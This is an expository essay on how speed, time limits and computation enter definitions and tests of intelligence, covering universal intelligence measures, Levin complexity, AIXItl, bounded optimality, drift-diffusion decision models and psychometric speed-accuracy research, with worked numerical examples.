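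These definitions differ on slow oracles. Newell and Simon's wording excludes an oracle that is too slow for its situation, but doesn't specify how slow that is. Kurzweil's allows a slow oracle to be intelligent if it makes the best possible use of slow hardware, so both of Dennett's twins could qualify. Under Wang's definition, the exhaustive chess player shows no intelligence, because it works only when it has all the time it needs. The imagined supercomputer is a problem for Wang if its resources are sufficient for every task. But any finite machine will run short of resources on some problem, and its behaviour on that problem could still show intelligence in his sense.

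Legg and Hutter agree that efficiency is important. They call the ratio of intelligence to computation the efficiency of intelligence, and describe the search for algorithms that maximize it as a key goal of AI. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether "intelligence" should refer to the achievement or the ratio.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a different kind of ratio. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Roughly, a system scores higher if it masters tasks unlike those it has met before, and lower if it needed more experience or built-in knowledge to do so. Chollet mentions that one could also measure efficiency in time and computation, but he leaves both out of his main formula.

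Suppose one learner masters a game after seeing three examples, but spends a year thinking about them. Another needs 3,000 examples and spends one second on each, so it finishes in 50 minutes. If they start with the same knowledge and end with the same skill, the first learner is more intelligent on Chollet's measure, because it used a thousandth of the experience. Someone who needed a player the same day would still choose the second. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence also favours the first learner if each example uses up a turn. Both measures therefore reward drawing good conclusions from little data, but neither limits how long a learner may take to reach them.

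### Rewarding speed without rewarding haste

The most obvious way to include time is to divide an agent's success by the time or computation it uses. In 2010, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed such a measure, in which success at a goal counts for less the more computing resources the agent consumes. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber cite it as a simple example of weighting performance by resources, but they consider the whole approach seriously flawed because it favours what they call hyperactive agents, which act extremely fast and at random.

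Suppose a careful agent earns a reward of 0.9 after thinking for one second, while a hyperactive agent earns 0.01 after a thousandth of a second. Dividing reward by time gives

0.9 ÷ 1 = 0.9 and 0.01 ÷ 0.001 = 10.

The hyperactive agent scores 11 times as much, although it has achieved almost nothing. If it acted ten times faster and earned the same tiny reward, its score would rise to 100.

Schaul and colleagues prefer to give every agent the same time budget, and they measure its average reward over the attempts it completes within that budget. Adding up the rewards would still favor the hyperactive agent, which can make 1,000 attempts in one second and collect a total reward of 10. Its average reward is 0.01 per attempt, compared with 0.9 for the careful agent.

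*On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time* (Hernández-Orallo, 2010) examines how to compare several agents on one task in a limited period. In its example, a ball alternates between two cells, and a robot earns 0.1 each time it presses the button that matches the ball's position. A third button never earns anything. One robot presses the same button three times a second and is right half the time, so it earns 4.5 in 30 seconds. Another presses buttons at random ten times a second and is right a third of the time, so it earns 10. A robot that pressed three times a second and was always right would earn only 9.

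Another of his examples involves students who work through a series of exercises for half an hour.

| Student | Exercises done | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and careful | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Moderately fast | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| Fast | 42 | 18 | 43% |
| Guesses at random | 5,000 | 50 | 1% |

Ranking the students by their number of right answers exactly reverses their ranking by the share they got right. A compromise between the two may suit a particular job, but Hernández-Orallo argues that none works for every task. If more speed always means a higher score, a fast enough guesser will beat a good student. A tester could cap the bonus for speed, but would then have to decide where to set the cap.

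Another remedy is to make guessing worthless. In what Hernández-Orallo calls a balanced environment, rewards range from −1 to 1, and a random agent's expected total is 0 however many attempts it makes. Legg and Veness achieved the same effect in their test by running each environment twice, once with the rewards reversed. But a fast agent that is only slightly better than a guesser can still accumulate a larger total than a slow expert, so the tester still needs to average the rewards.

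### Environments that wait and environments that don't

Even with a fixed time budget, the tester must decide what happens while an agent is thinking. Schaul and colleagues describe two arrangements. In a paused environment, such as chess without a clock, nothing changes until the agent acts. In an unpaused one, such as driving, the environment keeps changing, and the agent counts as passing its turn until it makes a decision.

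Suppose an agent always finds the best move but needs ten seconds to do so. If the game pauses until it moves, it plays perfectly. If the game instead advances every second, the agent misses nine turns out of ten, and its move may no longer suit the position by the time it acts. An agent that finds decent moves in one second would lose to it in the paused game but probably beat it in the unpaused one. A slow agent's result therefore depends on whether the tester pauses the game, even though its reasoning is the same either way.

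Dennett's twins score the same in every paused environment if their time budgets are long enough. In an unpaused one, the slow twin passes on almost every turn. Dennett's verdict on the twins assumes unpaused environments, although the slow twin's late proof fits a paused one. Hutter's thought experiment in which only the world speeds up also requires an unpaused environment, because the agent wouldn't notice any difference in a paused one.

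Schaul and colleagues prefer environments that keep running while the agent thinks, because the effect of a delay then depends on the task. A ten-second delay is harmless in postal chess and disastrous at a crossroads, and the tester doesn't have to invent a penalty for either.

The main objection to Legg and Hutter's claim that resource limits are superfluous also fails in unpaused environments. If time runs on while an agent thinks, a fast agent and a slow one running the same program behave differently, because the slow one passes more often. They are different agents with different rules π, and they generally get different scores under the same formula. Resource limits are therefore superfluous if passing counts as an action and the environment keeps running, but not if it pauses while the agent thinks.

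*A Measure of Real-Time Intelligence* develops this idea into a separate measure. The environment can change at any step of the agent's computation, so an agent that computes inefficiently tends to fall behind. The paper proves that some agents come arbitrarily close to the highest possible score.

Schaul and colleagues also let agents learn before they are scored. An agent decides when to move from a learning phase to an evaluation phase, and it cannot go back. Rewards from the learning phase don't count, so the agent can explore freely and has no reason to hide its ability early on to show a large improvement later. An agent that never moves to the evaluation phase scores zero, however much it has learned. A silent indecisive oracle would score zero under this rule, and so would a slow oracle that was still preparing when its time ran out.

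A tester who doesn't want to choose one time budget can use several. In one of their schemes, half of the environments have some basic time budget, a quarter have twice that, an eighth have four times that, and so on, so the tester spends about the same total time at each budget. This weighting heavily penalizes slow systems. Suppose the basic budget is one minute, and system S has 95 of 100 answers right after a day and none before. The shortest budget longer than a day is 2¹¹ minutes, and budgets of that length or more have only 1/2,048 of the total weight. S would score less than 0.0005, while system F, which has 60 right after a minute, would score at least 0.60. The scheme is convenient for testers with limited time, but that doesn't show that late answers are worth so little.

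### Tests for subjects of unknown speed

A tester may not know in advance how much time a subject needs. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, proposed a test meant to work for any biological or artificial system, at any level of ability and any speed. The test is an anytime algorithm whose score becomes more accurate the longer it runs. They defined four versions, which differ in whether they include time and whether they allow interruption.

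*On the universality of cognitive tests* explains how the version of the test that includes time adapts to its subject. The test begins with very fast exchanges and slows down if the subject does badly. The difficulty of the environments also changes with the subject's performance. The final score reflects the complexity and speed of the environments the subject can handle, rather than the subject's average performance over all environments.

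Starting with a short time limit keeps the search brief. Suppose a test allows one millisecond for the first answer and doubles the limit after every failure. After 27 doublings the limit is more than a day, and all the attempts up to and including that one take about three days in total. A tester who started with a limit of one day could spend months on a subject that needed only milliseconds. But the same doubling would take up to 279 years to test an oracle that needed a century, so a very slow subject still takes a long time to test even when the test adapts.

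*On the universality of cognitive tests* distinguishes the time a subject has to answer from the time it can see the question. Ayumu, a chimpanzee, could note where the numbers 1 to 9 were on a screen after seeing them for only 60 milliseconds. Many people would struggle to locate even one number in that time. A person who failed might be able to reason about the numbers but not have had time to read them.

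The paper proposes that, when speed is not part of the ability being tested, testers try different time limits and ways of presenting the task and keep the subject's best result. A subject that succeeds at any speed, even a slow oracle, gets full credit. It is hard to know when to stop testing, because a failure at every limit so far may mean that the subject lacks the ability or that it needs a longer limit. The paper acknowledges that finding suitable conditions for an animal can take decades, and that a tester can never be sure of having found the best ones.

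An early trial gave people and simple learning programs the same exercises through different interfaces, and the people did not clearly outperform the programs. The prototype test did not adapt to its subjects, and the paper concludes that it did not measure intelligence properly. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how well an adaptive test would work.

### Stopping while ahead

Averages and balanced rewards remove the advantage of hyperactivity, but Hernández-Orallo found that an agent can still cheat by acting at random until its average is good and then doing nothing for the rest of the test. If each action earns 1 or −1 with equal probability, half of these agents win on their first action and stop with a perfect average of 1. The others continue until their wins outnumber their losses. If the test is long enough, the expected final average is about 0.58, although the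 agent knows nothing about the task. A fast agent can do this near the start of a test without knowing when the test will end.

To prevent this, Hernández-Orallo reduces the number of actions that count as the agent stays idle. If an agent has made n actions, the last of them at time t, and the test has now lasted for time τ, the score is the average of only the first

n × t/τ

actions, rounded down. Suppose an agent makes 100 actions in ten seconds and then stops. After 20 seconds only its first 50 actions count, and after 100 seconds only its first ten. Once more than 1,000 seconds have passed, none of them count. Hernández-Orallo proves that in a balanced environment, a random agent cannot use any stopping policy to keep a score above zero in the long run.

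The rule can be unfair to a slow oracle. If the oracle has given one answer, n is 1 and t/τ falls below 1 as soon as any more time passes, so the number of actions that count is rounded down to zero. A correct proof that took a century would stop counting a moment after it arrived. The oracle could have a score again after giving a second answer, but the rule suits tests with many short exercises better than tests with a single hard question.

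The rule also does not eliminate every advantage from timing. An agent can still gain by waiting whenever its present score is higher than the score it expects after its next action, as long as it does not wait too long. Hernández-Orallo accepts this, partly because timing actions well requires some knowledge of the task and so can help distinguish good agents from bad ones.

### Levin's measure of complexity and time

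The methods above put a price on an agent's time. The computer scientist Leonid Levin had introduced a way to include running time in the complexity of a problem. Kolmogorov complexity considers only the length of a program, so a very short program counts as simple even if it takes a billion years to run. In Levin's measure, the cost of a program is

length in bits + log₂(number of steps it runs for),

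and the complexity of an object is the lowest cost of any program that produces it.

Suppose two programs print the same answer. One is 100 bits long and runs for 2⁵⁰ steps, or about 10¹⁵. The other is 130 bits long and runs for 2¹⁰ steps, or about 1,000. The shorter program is simpler if only length counts, but Levin's measure gives 100 + 50 = 150 for the shorter program and 130 + 10 = 140 for the longer one. The longer program scores lower because its extra 30 bits cut the running time by a factor of 2⁴⁰, which takes 40 off the total.

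The logarithm appears because Levin's measure is roughly the logarithm of the time needed to find a program by search. Levin also described such a search, which runs all possible programs in parallel and gives each one a share of the time that halves with every extra bit of length. It would get an answer from the short program after roughly 2¹⁵⁰ steps and from the long one after roughly 2¹⁴⁰, about 1,000 times sooner.

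A logarithmic penalty on time is mild. Taking a million times as many steps adds only 20 bits to a program's penalty, and running for a century instead of a second on the same machine adds fewer than 32. Dennett's twins take the same number of steps, so they would receive the same penalty unless the tester counted seconds.

Schaul and colleagues suggest weighting environments by a version of this measure, so that an environment counts for less if it is long to describe or slow to run. Adding the logarithm of the running time to the description length is the same as dividing the environment's weight by its running time. They reject this division for agents, but it does no harm here because environments aren't scored and no agent gains by being hasty.

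The C-test, which Hernández-Orallo helped to develop, uses Levin's measure to set the difficulty of puzzles like those in IQ tests. The series a, d, g, j, … (next letter m) has a complexity of 9, and the series a, a, z, c, y, e, x, … (next letter g) has a complexity of 12. Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that, as far as they knew, this was the only formal definition of intelligence to have produced a usable test. Levin's measure can be computed, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, but computing it is slow. According to Legg and Veness, finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program for the C-test meant running more than two trillion programs.

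### Slow oracles with guarantees

Mathematicians have also described slow oracles precisely enough to calculate how long they would take. Hutter designed AIXItl as a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each one for at most time t before each action.

Before it starts, AIXItl searches for proofs that particular programs never overestimate the reward they will earn. At every turn it runs the programs for which it found a proof. Each one outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. Without the proofs, a program could determine the action just by outputting an inflated estimate. Hutter proved that, in a precise sense based on these provable estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any agent within the same limits on time and length.

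There are about 2ˡ programs to run, so the time for each action grows as t × 2ˡ. If l is 100, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs. At one second per program, each action would take about 4 × 10²² years, or about three trillion times the age of the universe. Even at a millionth of a second per program, it would take about three million times the age of the universe. Few interesting programs would fit in 100 bits, which can store only about 12 characters of text. A computer a million times faster could raise l only from 100 to 120 in the same time.

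These figures are for one processor. Since the programs run independently, 10³⁰ processors could run them all in little more than the time one program takes.

AIXItl's guarantee is relative to agents that think for time t, but AIXItl needs about 2ˡ times as long. An agent that plays reasonably well within time t will therefore beat AIXItl whenever the time budget is too short for AIXItl to act. The proof shows that AIXItl eventually gets excellent results, but not that it is at least as accurate as its rivals at every time budget.

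Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) comes closer to a guarantee about speed. It describes a single algorithm that can take any well-defined problem and solve it almost as fast as the best program for that problem, provided that someone could prove that the program is correct and how long it takes. The algorithm searches through proofs to find such programs while also running the most promising program found so far. For any provably correct program p, the time it takes on an input x is at most

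5 × T(x) + d × S(x) + c.

T(x) is a provable limit on the running time of p, and S(x) is the time it takes to calculate that limit. c and d depend on p but not on the size of the input. When the limit is quick to calculate, the algorithm therefore takes at most about five times as long as p on large enough inputs.

An input has to be enormous to be "large enough", because c grows exponentially with the length of the proof about p. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, c would be at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰¹. If p sorts a list of n items in n² steps, the 5n² in the formula reaches c only when n is more than 10¹⁵⁰, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. For any list that could exist, almost all of the time allowed by the guarantee is for the search, and p's speed barely affects the total.

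The guarantee is still a real result about how quickly running time grows with problem size, which is what computer scientists usually mean when they call an algorithm fast. But a system that has spent 10³⁰⁰ steps searching for proofs may not yet have sorted a list of three names. The search does not depend on the input, so someone who had finished it could save the program it found and use it on every later list without searching again.

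## Mathematical models of when to stop thinking

Someone with three names to sort should use whatever method they already have, even a slow one, rather than take 10³⁰⁰ steps to look for a better one. How long to keep looking depends on the benefit of more thought and the resources it would use.

If thinking took no time or effort, there would never be a reason to stop. Good proved in 1967 that someone who follows standard decision theory never does worse, on average, by looking at evidence before choosing if getting it takes no time, effort or money, and does better if the evidence might change the choice. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, reports the usual view that apparent exceptions overlook some downside of learning. If further thought works like further evidence, a reasoner with unlimited patience could keep putting off a conclusion without making a mistake.

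### Putting a price on thought

Good later used "type II rationality" to mean maximising expected utility while allowing for the time and effort of deliberation. Type I rationality ignores that time and effort.

The disadvantage of thinking longer often comes from a deadline. In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) imagined a robot that has to classify objects on a conveyor belt. The robot first sees each object as it clears a partition, and has to react before the object reaches the end of the belt. The longer it analyses the image, the more likely it is to be right, but the available time varies.

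Dean and Boddy coined the term "anytime algorithm" and showed how to divide time among several such algorithms when returns diminish. Suppose a robot's first second of analysis raises its chance of classifying an object correctly by 30 percentage points, and the next second raises it by 10. With two objects and two seconds, the robot gains 60 points by giving each object one second, but only 40 by giving both seconds to one object. In general, the robot should spend each moment on the object where more analysis would help most before that object's deadline. A procedure that produces nothing until it finishes doesn't allow this kind of sharing.

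In the late 1980s, the AI researchers Eric Horvitz, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald studied how a program could estimate the value of a further computation before doing it. Suppose a chess player thinks that move A wins 60% of the time and move B 50%. Another minute's analysis has a one in five chance of showing that B really wins 90% of the time, and otherwise will show that it wins 40%. The player would switch to B only after good news, so the chance of winning rises to

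0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%.

The minute is worth six percentage points. The player should use it if having less time later in the game would lose the player two points, but not if it would lose ten. If the analysis could never raise B above 58%, it would be worth nothing, because the player would choose A anyway.

A reasoner who looks only one step ahead can still stop too early. If B's strength becomes clear only after two minutes of thought, each minute seems worthless when considered separately. Looking further ahead avoids this mistake but takes more thought. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out that deciding what to think about is often harder than the original problem. A player could therefore spend more time deciding whether to keep thinking than the extra thinking would take.

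### Choosing a program instead of an answer

Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by judging the program that makes the decisions, not each decision separately. Their standard is bounded optimality. Of all the programs a particular machine can run, the bounded-optimal one achieves the highest expected value in the environments where it has to work. They contrast it with a chess program that finds the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long, so the machine loses on time before it can play the move.

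Three decision procedures illustrate the standard. They can run one after another, and if a deadline arrives, the machine uses the best recommendation it has so far.

| Procedure | Running time | Quality of its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| Long | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

The procedure that gives the best answers is not always the best one to run. With a known deadline of eight seconds, the best program runs the long procedure. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten seconds, the long procedure finishes in time in only 30% of cases, so its expected quality is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The medium procedure alone has an expected quality of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running the short procedure and then the medium one also gives 0.25.

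The best program also depends on the speed of the machine. On a machine half as fast, the long procedure takes 14 seconds and the medium one takes 10, so only the short one meets an eight-second deadline. This complicates the comparison between Dennett's twins, because a program that steers a body well on the fast machine would be a poor choice for the slow one, which might do better with a few crude reflexes.

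Russell and Subramanian tested these ideas by simulating a machine that reads postcodes and must sort each letter before the next arrives. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of procedures did about 7% better than the best single procedure, with no extra computing power. The advantage grew as the gaps between letters became less regular.

They also propose a test that distinguishes a slow machine from a bad program. A program passes if some fixed speed-up would let it do at least as well as any other program running on the original machine, in every sufficiently complex environment. The slow twin's program passes with a millionfold speed-up. The program that tries every arrangement of pigeons in holes fails because no fixed speed-up is enough. Because the test allows any constant factor, however large, it is better at detecting hopeless methods than at ranking reasonable ones.

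A designer can make up for not knowing the deadline by using a machine four times as fast. In one construction, the machine runs a program suited to a deadline of one second, then one suited to two seconds, then four, and so on. On the faster machine, this sequence does at least as well at every moment as the best program for the actual deadlines does on the original machine.

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply a similar standard to people in what they call resource-rational analysis. They ask which strategy would make the best use of a mind's limited time and computing power, and compare people's behaviour with that strategy instead of with a perfect reasoner's. Almost any mistake can look sensible if researchers assume that thinking takes enough time and effort, so they need evidence for that assumption that doesn't come from the mistakes themselves.

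### A model of weighing evidence

One model makes the trade-off between speed and accuracy exact. Suppose someone knows that a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, but not which side. Each head multiplies the odds that heads is the favoured side by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. If they stop as soon as one side leads by eight flips, the odds that it is the favoured side are about 26 to 1, so they will be wrong about 3.8% of the time. This takes 37 flips on average, whereas someone who fixed the number of flips in advance would need about 75 to be as accurate, because they would keep flipping after the answer had become clear.

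George Barnard and Abraham Wald independently developed the sequential probability ratio test during the Second World War. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that, for any given error rates, no other method needs fewer observations on average. Psychologists use the continuous version, the drift-diffusion model, to model quick choices between two alternatives, such as whether a cloud of flickering dots is drifting left or right. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) analyses this model in detail.

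Let x be the evidence gathered so far, counted as positive when it favours the right answer. It starts at 0 and changes in each short interval dt by

dx = A dt + dW.

The drift A is the average rate at which evidence for the right answer accumulates. The unit noise dW has mean 0 and variance dt. The reasoner's stopping rule is to answer when x reaches the threshold θ, which gives the right answer, or −θ, which gives the wrong one.

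As with the coin, the evidence translates into odds. When the total favours one answer by θ, the odds on that answer are e^(2Aθ) to 1, so

error rate = 1/(1 + e^(2Aθ)).

The mean time follows from the error rate. The noise averages out to zero, so the average value of x at the end is A times the mean time. That value is also θ multiplied by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which works out as θ × tanh(Aθ), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. Therefore

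mean time = (θ/A) × tanh(Aθ).

Bogacz and colleagues give the same formulas, with an extra symbol for the amount of noise. The three systems below are invented, and their results come from putting numbers into the formulas.

| System | Drift A | Threshold θ | Errors | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 1 | 1 | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| Cautious | 1 | 2 | 1.8% | 1.93 |
| Sharp | 2 | 1 | 1.8% | 0.48 |

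Cautious makes fewer errors than Hasty only because it waits longer. Hasty is more accurate early on but levels off at 88%, while Cautious eventually reaches 98%, so their time–accuracy curves cross. Sharp's curve dominates both.

The difference is clearer without the stopping rule. Suppose a tester makes all three gather evidence for exactly one unit of time and then answer. Hasty and Cautious are both right 84% of the time, because they gather evidence equally well. Sharp is right 98% of the time.

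The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes drift as reflecting both the ability of the person deciding and how easy the options are to tell apart. Two systems' drifts can therefore be compared only if the systems are given the same questions.

A reasoner of this kind always answers eventually, unlike the silent oracle for the halting problem. Even if the drift is zero, meaning there is no real evidence, noise carries x to one of the thresholds in an average time of θ². The answer is then no better than a coin toss, although the process looks just like ordinary deliberation.

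### Four times the speed or twice the signal

Cautious and Sharp make the same share of errors, but Cautious takes exactly four times as long. Suppose Cautious runs four times faster, noise included, so that it gathers as much evidence in one unit of time as it used to gather in four. Its drift and the variance of its noise both rise from 1 to 4, so the standard deviation is now 2. Its threshold is still 2.

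The scale of evidence is arbitrary, and Bogacz and colleagues note that dividing drift, noise and threshold by the same number changes neither the error rate nor the mean time. Dividing the sped-up Cautious's values by 2 gives a drift of 2, a noise of 1 and a threshold of 1, which are Sharp's values. The two are therefore the same process, and their answering times have the same spread as well as the same average. Within this model, nobody could tell from a record of answers and times whether a system had run faster or had received better evidence.

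The noise has to speed up along with the drift. If the drift rose to 4 while the noise stayed at 1 and the threshold at 2, errors would fall to about one in nine million, because the evidence would be much better as well as faster.

How quickly a system reaches a given accuracy depends on the ratio of drift to noise, squared. Bogacz and colleagues call this squared ratio the signal-to-noise ratio. It is measured per unit of time, so it is a kind of speed. Doubling the drift has the same effect as running four times faster. A system with a tenth of Hasty's drift would need 100 times as long, about 76 units, to match Hasty's accuracy.

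Someone who could count the two systems' thinking steps might still tell them apart, because the sped-up Cautious takes as many steps as before, while Sharp may need only a quarter as many.

### Where speed and better evidence differ

The equivalence assumes that a faster system can always get more evidence of the same kind, but often it can't. Suppose all the evidence about a question is on a recording that holds as much as Cautious normally gathers in one unit of time. After using all of it, Cautious would be right 84% of the time. Running four times faster, it would finish in a quarter of the time but be no more accurate. A system that could extract twice as strong a signal from the same recording would be right 98% of the time. The same problem occurs when evidence arrives at a rate the system can't speed up, as it did for Hutter's sped-up agent.

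Speed also does not help when a system makes the same mistake every time it considers a question. In the basic model, enough time removes any error, because the drift always points towards the right answer. Bogacz and colleagues also consider a version in which the drift varies from one question to another. If the drift averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, it is negative on about 2.3% of questions. On those questions the evidence leads towards the wrong answer, so more thought makes an error more likely. With a drift of −1, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 increases the chance of error from 88% to 98%.

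However long this system thinks, its overall error rate cannot fall below 2.3%. A speed-up does not change this limit, because it multiplies the average drift and its spread by the same factor. Raising the average drift to 2 without increasing the spread would lower the limit to about 0.003%. A speed-up is therefore no longer equivalent to better evidence, because only better evidence reduces the errors that time cannot remove.

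A faulty method can also limit accuracy. In another model that Bogacz and colleagues analyse, old evidence fades as new evidence arrives. Suppose evidence loses 86% of its weight over one unit of time, and the drift and noise are both 1. The total soon stops growing, because new evidence only replaces what has faded. A tester who demanded an answer would then find errors on about 16% of questions, however long they waited. If the system instead answers only when the total reaches a high threshold, it may fail to answer many questions within any reasonable time. The opposite fault, in which early impressions reinforce themselves at the same rate, leads to the same 16%. Running either system faster would also speed up the fading or the reinforcement, so the errors would remain. A method that kept all its evidence at full weight could reduce them towards zero.

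### More accurate, but achieving less

A reasoner with many questions to answer has to consider what it could be doing with its time. Bogacz and colleagues measure achievement by the reward rate, the number of right answers per unit of time. If there is a pause of D units between questions and no other delay, it is

(1 − error rate)/(mean time + D).

Suppose the pause is 2 units. These results are again arithmetic from the formula.

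| System | Questions answered in 1,000 units | Right | Wrong | Right answers per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 362 | 319 | 43 | 0.32 |
| Cautious | 255 | 250 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Sharp | 403 | 396 | 7 | 0.40 |

Like Hernández-Orallo's slow and careful student, Cautious is more accurate than Hasty but gets fewer questions right, because it answers so many fewer.

Bogacz and colleagues prove that for any drift, noise and pause, exactly one threshold gives the highest reward rate. With a drift of 1 and a pause of 2 units, that threshold is about 0.65. A system using it would be wrong 21% of the time but would get about 0.33 right answers per unit of time, slightly more than Hasty. If the pause were 20 units, the best threshold would rise to about 1.8 and errors would fall to 2.6%, because extra thinking would add proportionally less to the total time per question. The system's ability is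 the same in both cases, so its error rate alone is a poor measure of how well it reasons.

The best threshold is also low for very hard questions. *A comparative study of drift diffusion and linear ballistic accumulator models* explains that when the evidence is very noisy, even prolonged thought does little better than guessing. With a drift of 0.1 and a pause of 2 units, the best policy is to answer almost at once, which produces wrong answers about 49.5% of the time. An observer might think these answers careless, but a more careful reasoner with the same drift would get fewer right in the same time. Very easy questions also call for quick answers, because a little evidence is enough.

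All this assumes that the only loss from a wrong answer is the time spent on it. If each error cancelled about 1.8 right answers, Hasty and Cautious would do equally well, and Cautious would do better with any larger penalty.

A fixed threshold also makes sense only if all the questions are about equally hard. If some have strong evidence and others almost none, a long wait suggests that the current question is one with almost none. A reasoner who notices this should settle for less evidence and move on. To fit the behaviour of real subjects, researchers had sometimes added a threshold that falls with time. Huang and Rao (2013), in *Reward Optimization in the Primate Brain*, argue that this extra assumption is unnecessary. In their model, the reasoner uses the evidence to estimate both the direction of the moving dots and the strength of the motion, and acts on those estimates to maximise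 its expected future rewards. It can then use what it has learned about a question's difficulty to decide when to give up.

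## Studies of people: are faster thinkers better thinkers?

People taking a test also have to decide when to give up on a question. A quick answer may come from someone who thinks fast, someone who found the question easy, or someone who stopped trying. For about a century, psychologists have tried to tell these people apart and to find out whether faster thinkers also reason better.

### Level, range and speed

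Thorndike and colleagues (1926), in *The Measurement of Intelligence*, separated three things that a test score usually combines. Level is how hard a task someone can do, range is how many tasks of the same difficulty they can do, and speed is how quickly they do them.

Their definition of difficulty leaves out speed. Roughly, one task is harder than another if fewer people succeed at it when everyone has so much time that more would make no difference. Under a short limit, a long task would look harder than it was, because slow workers would run out of time. But the psychologists did not want testers to wait indefinitely. They saw no point in giving children ten hours to complete one sentence just because one child in ten thousand might need more than nine.

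One illustration of a full measurement is a grid of 320 tasks, with 16 at each of 20 levels of difficulty. For each task, the tester records whether the person can do it and how long it takes. The results give a time–accuracy curve for each level of difficulty, while an ordinary test reduces these curves to a single number.

Thorndike and colleagues accepted that speed matters to some extent, since a mind that needed infinite time for each task would produce nothing. But they thought level was by far the most important, because nothing else can replace it. If a job requires 20 tasks a minute and the best worker does ten, an employer can also hire five ordinary people who do two a minute each. But if a task is too hard for everyone, hiring more people of the same level won't get it done. They added that a million dollars a day would be a low wage for someone from Mars who could learn to prevent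 war as Edward Jenner had learned to prevent smallpox.

The hiring argument supports giving a slow oracle credit for what it can eventually do, but only when people can divide the work.

The psychologists also gave a practical reason for timing people. Someone who can do harder tasks generally does the easier ones faster, so speed is easily gathered evidence of level. They first proposed calling the quicker of two otherwise equal minds "better", but then replaced the word with "quicker" to avoid implying that speed and level belong on the same scale.

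### What a timed score hides

In 1950, the psychologist Harold Gulliksen described two ideal kinds of test. A pure speed test has an unlimited supply of questions that are easy enough for everyone to answer correctly, so scores depend only on how fast people work. A pure power test has a fixed number of questions of varying difficulty and no time limit, so only the number of right answers counts.

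In *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling* (2009), the test theorist Wim van der Linden points out problems with both speed tests and power tests. People sometimes make mistakes on the easy questions in a speed test, and it is unclear how to count them. A power test gives two people the same score for the same number of right answers, even if one of them took far less time.

Most real tests have hard questions and a time limit, so their scores mix speed with ability. Suppose Anna and Ben have 30 minutes for 30 questions. Anna spends a minute on each question and gets 60% right, so she scores 18. Ben spends 90 seconds on each and gets 90% right, but he reaches only 20 questions, so he also scores 18. With 45 minutes, Ben would finish the test and score 27, while Anna would still score 18.

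One way to remove the effect of the time limit is to define ability without one, as the psychologist Louis Thurstone did in 1937. He defined a person's ability as the difficulty at which they have an even chance of doing a task "in infinite time". This definition depends only on the ceiling of the time–accuracy curve, so a slow oracle would get full credit. But it doesn't settle whether people have different ceilings, and van der Linden describes two later models that give opposite answers.

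In Edward Roskam's model, the odds of a right answer are

mental speed × time ÷ difficulty.

In Roskam's model, someone with even odds of solving a problem after one minute has a 90% chance of success after nine minutes and a 99% chance after 99. Everyone would eventually solve every problem, and a person with half the mental speed would need exactly twice as long, so people differ in ability only in how fast they are. In a model by Tianyou Wang and Bradley Hanson, the chance of success levels off at a value that depends on the person's ability and the question's difficulty. If that value is 50%, the person's chance will never rise above 50%, however long they think. Wang and Hanson considered Roskam's model suitable for speed tests and their own for tests that combine speed and power.

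### Two numbers for each person

Van der Linden's own approach, set out in full in *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items* (2005), gives each person an ability and a separate working speed. Each question also has two numbers, a difficulty and a time intensity, which is roughly the amount of work it takes. Adding up 40 small numbers takes a lot of work but isn't difficult, while a riddle may be difficult but take little work once someone sees the trick.

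In a simple version of the model, the typical time someone spends on a question is

time intensity ÷ working speed,

and the chance of a right answer is

1/(1 + e^(difficulty − ability)).

Suppose a question has a difficulty of 0 and takes someone of average speed 60 seconds. Carla works at one and a half times the average speed and has an ability of 1, so she typically takes 40 seconds and has a 73% chance of being right. Dan works at three-quarters of the average speed and has an ability of 2, so he typically takes 80 seconds and has an 88% chance of being right. Their times vary randomly around these values.

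The model's second level describes how ability and speed are correlated across a group of people. The correlation can be positive, zero or negative, so using the model doesn't require assuming that fast workers are able or that slow ones are careful. Researchers can estimate the correlation separately for each test.

Working speed in this model is the pace a person adopts, which may not be the fastest they can manage. If Dan hurried, he would probably make more mistakes, and the model would then give him a higher speed and a lower ability. Van der Linden stresses that this trade-off between speed and accuracy occurs within one person and may not appear when comparing different people, so we can't tell from a single test session how well Dan would do at Carla's pace. The model also assumes that people keep a steady pace and approach all questions in much the same way. Someone who rushes the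 last ten questions breaks this assumption, and later researchers have extended the model to allow for such changes.

### How closely speed goes with intelligence

Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who began the study of individual differences in reaction time, expected people with greater mental ability to respond faster. Schubert (2016) reports in *The relationship between mental speed and mental abilities* that Galton collected data from more than 10,000 people but found no meaningful link, because his measurements were unreliable and his statistical methods were limited.

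Modern researchers have people repeat very simple tasks many times on a computer. In the Hick task, for example, a signal appears in one of several places on a screen, and the person presses the matching key. Almost everyone presses the right key, so people differ mainly in how long they take.

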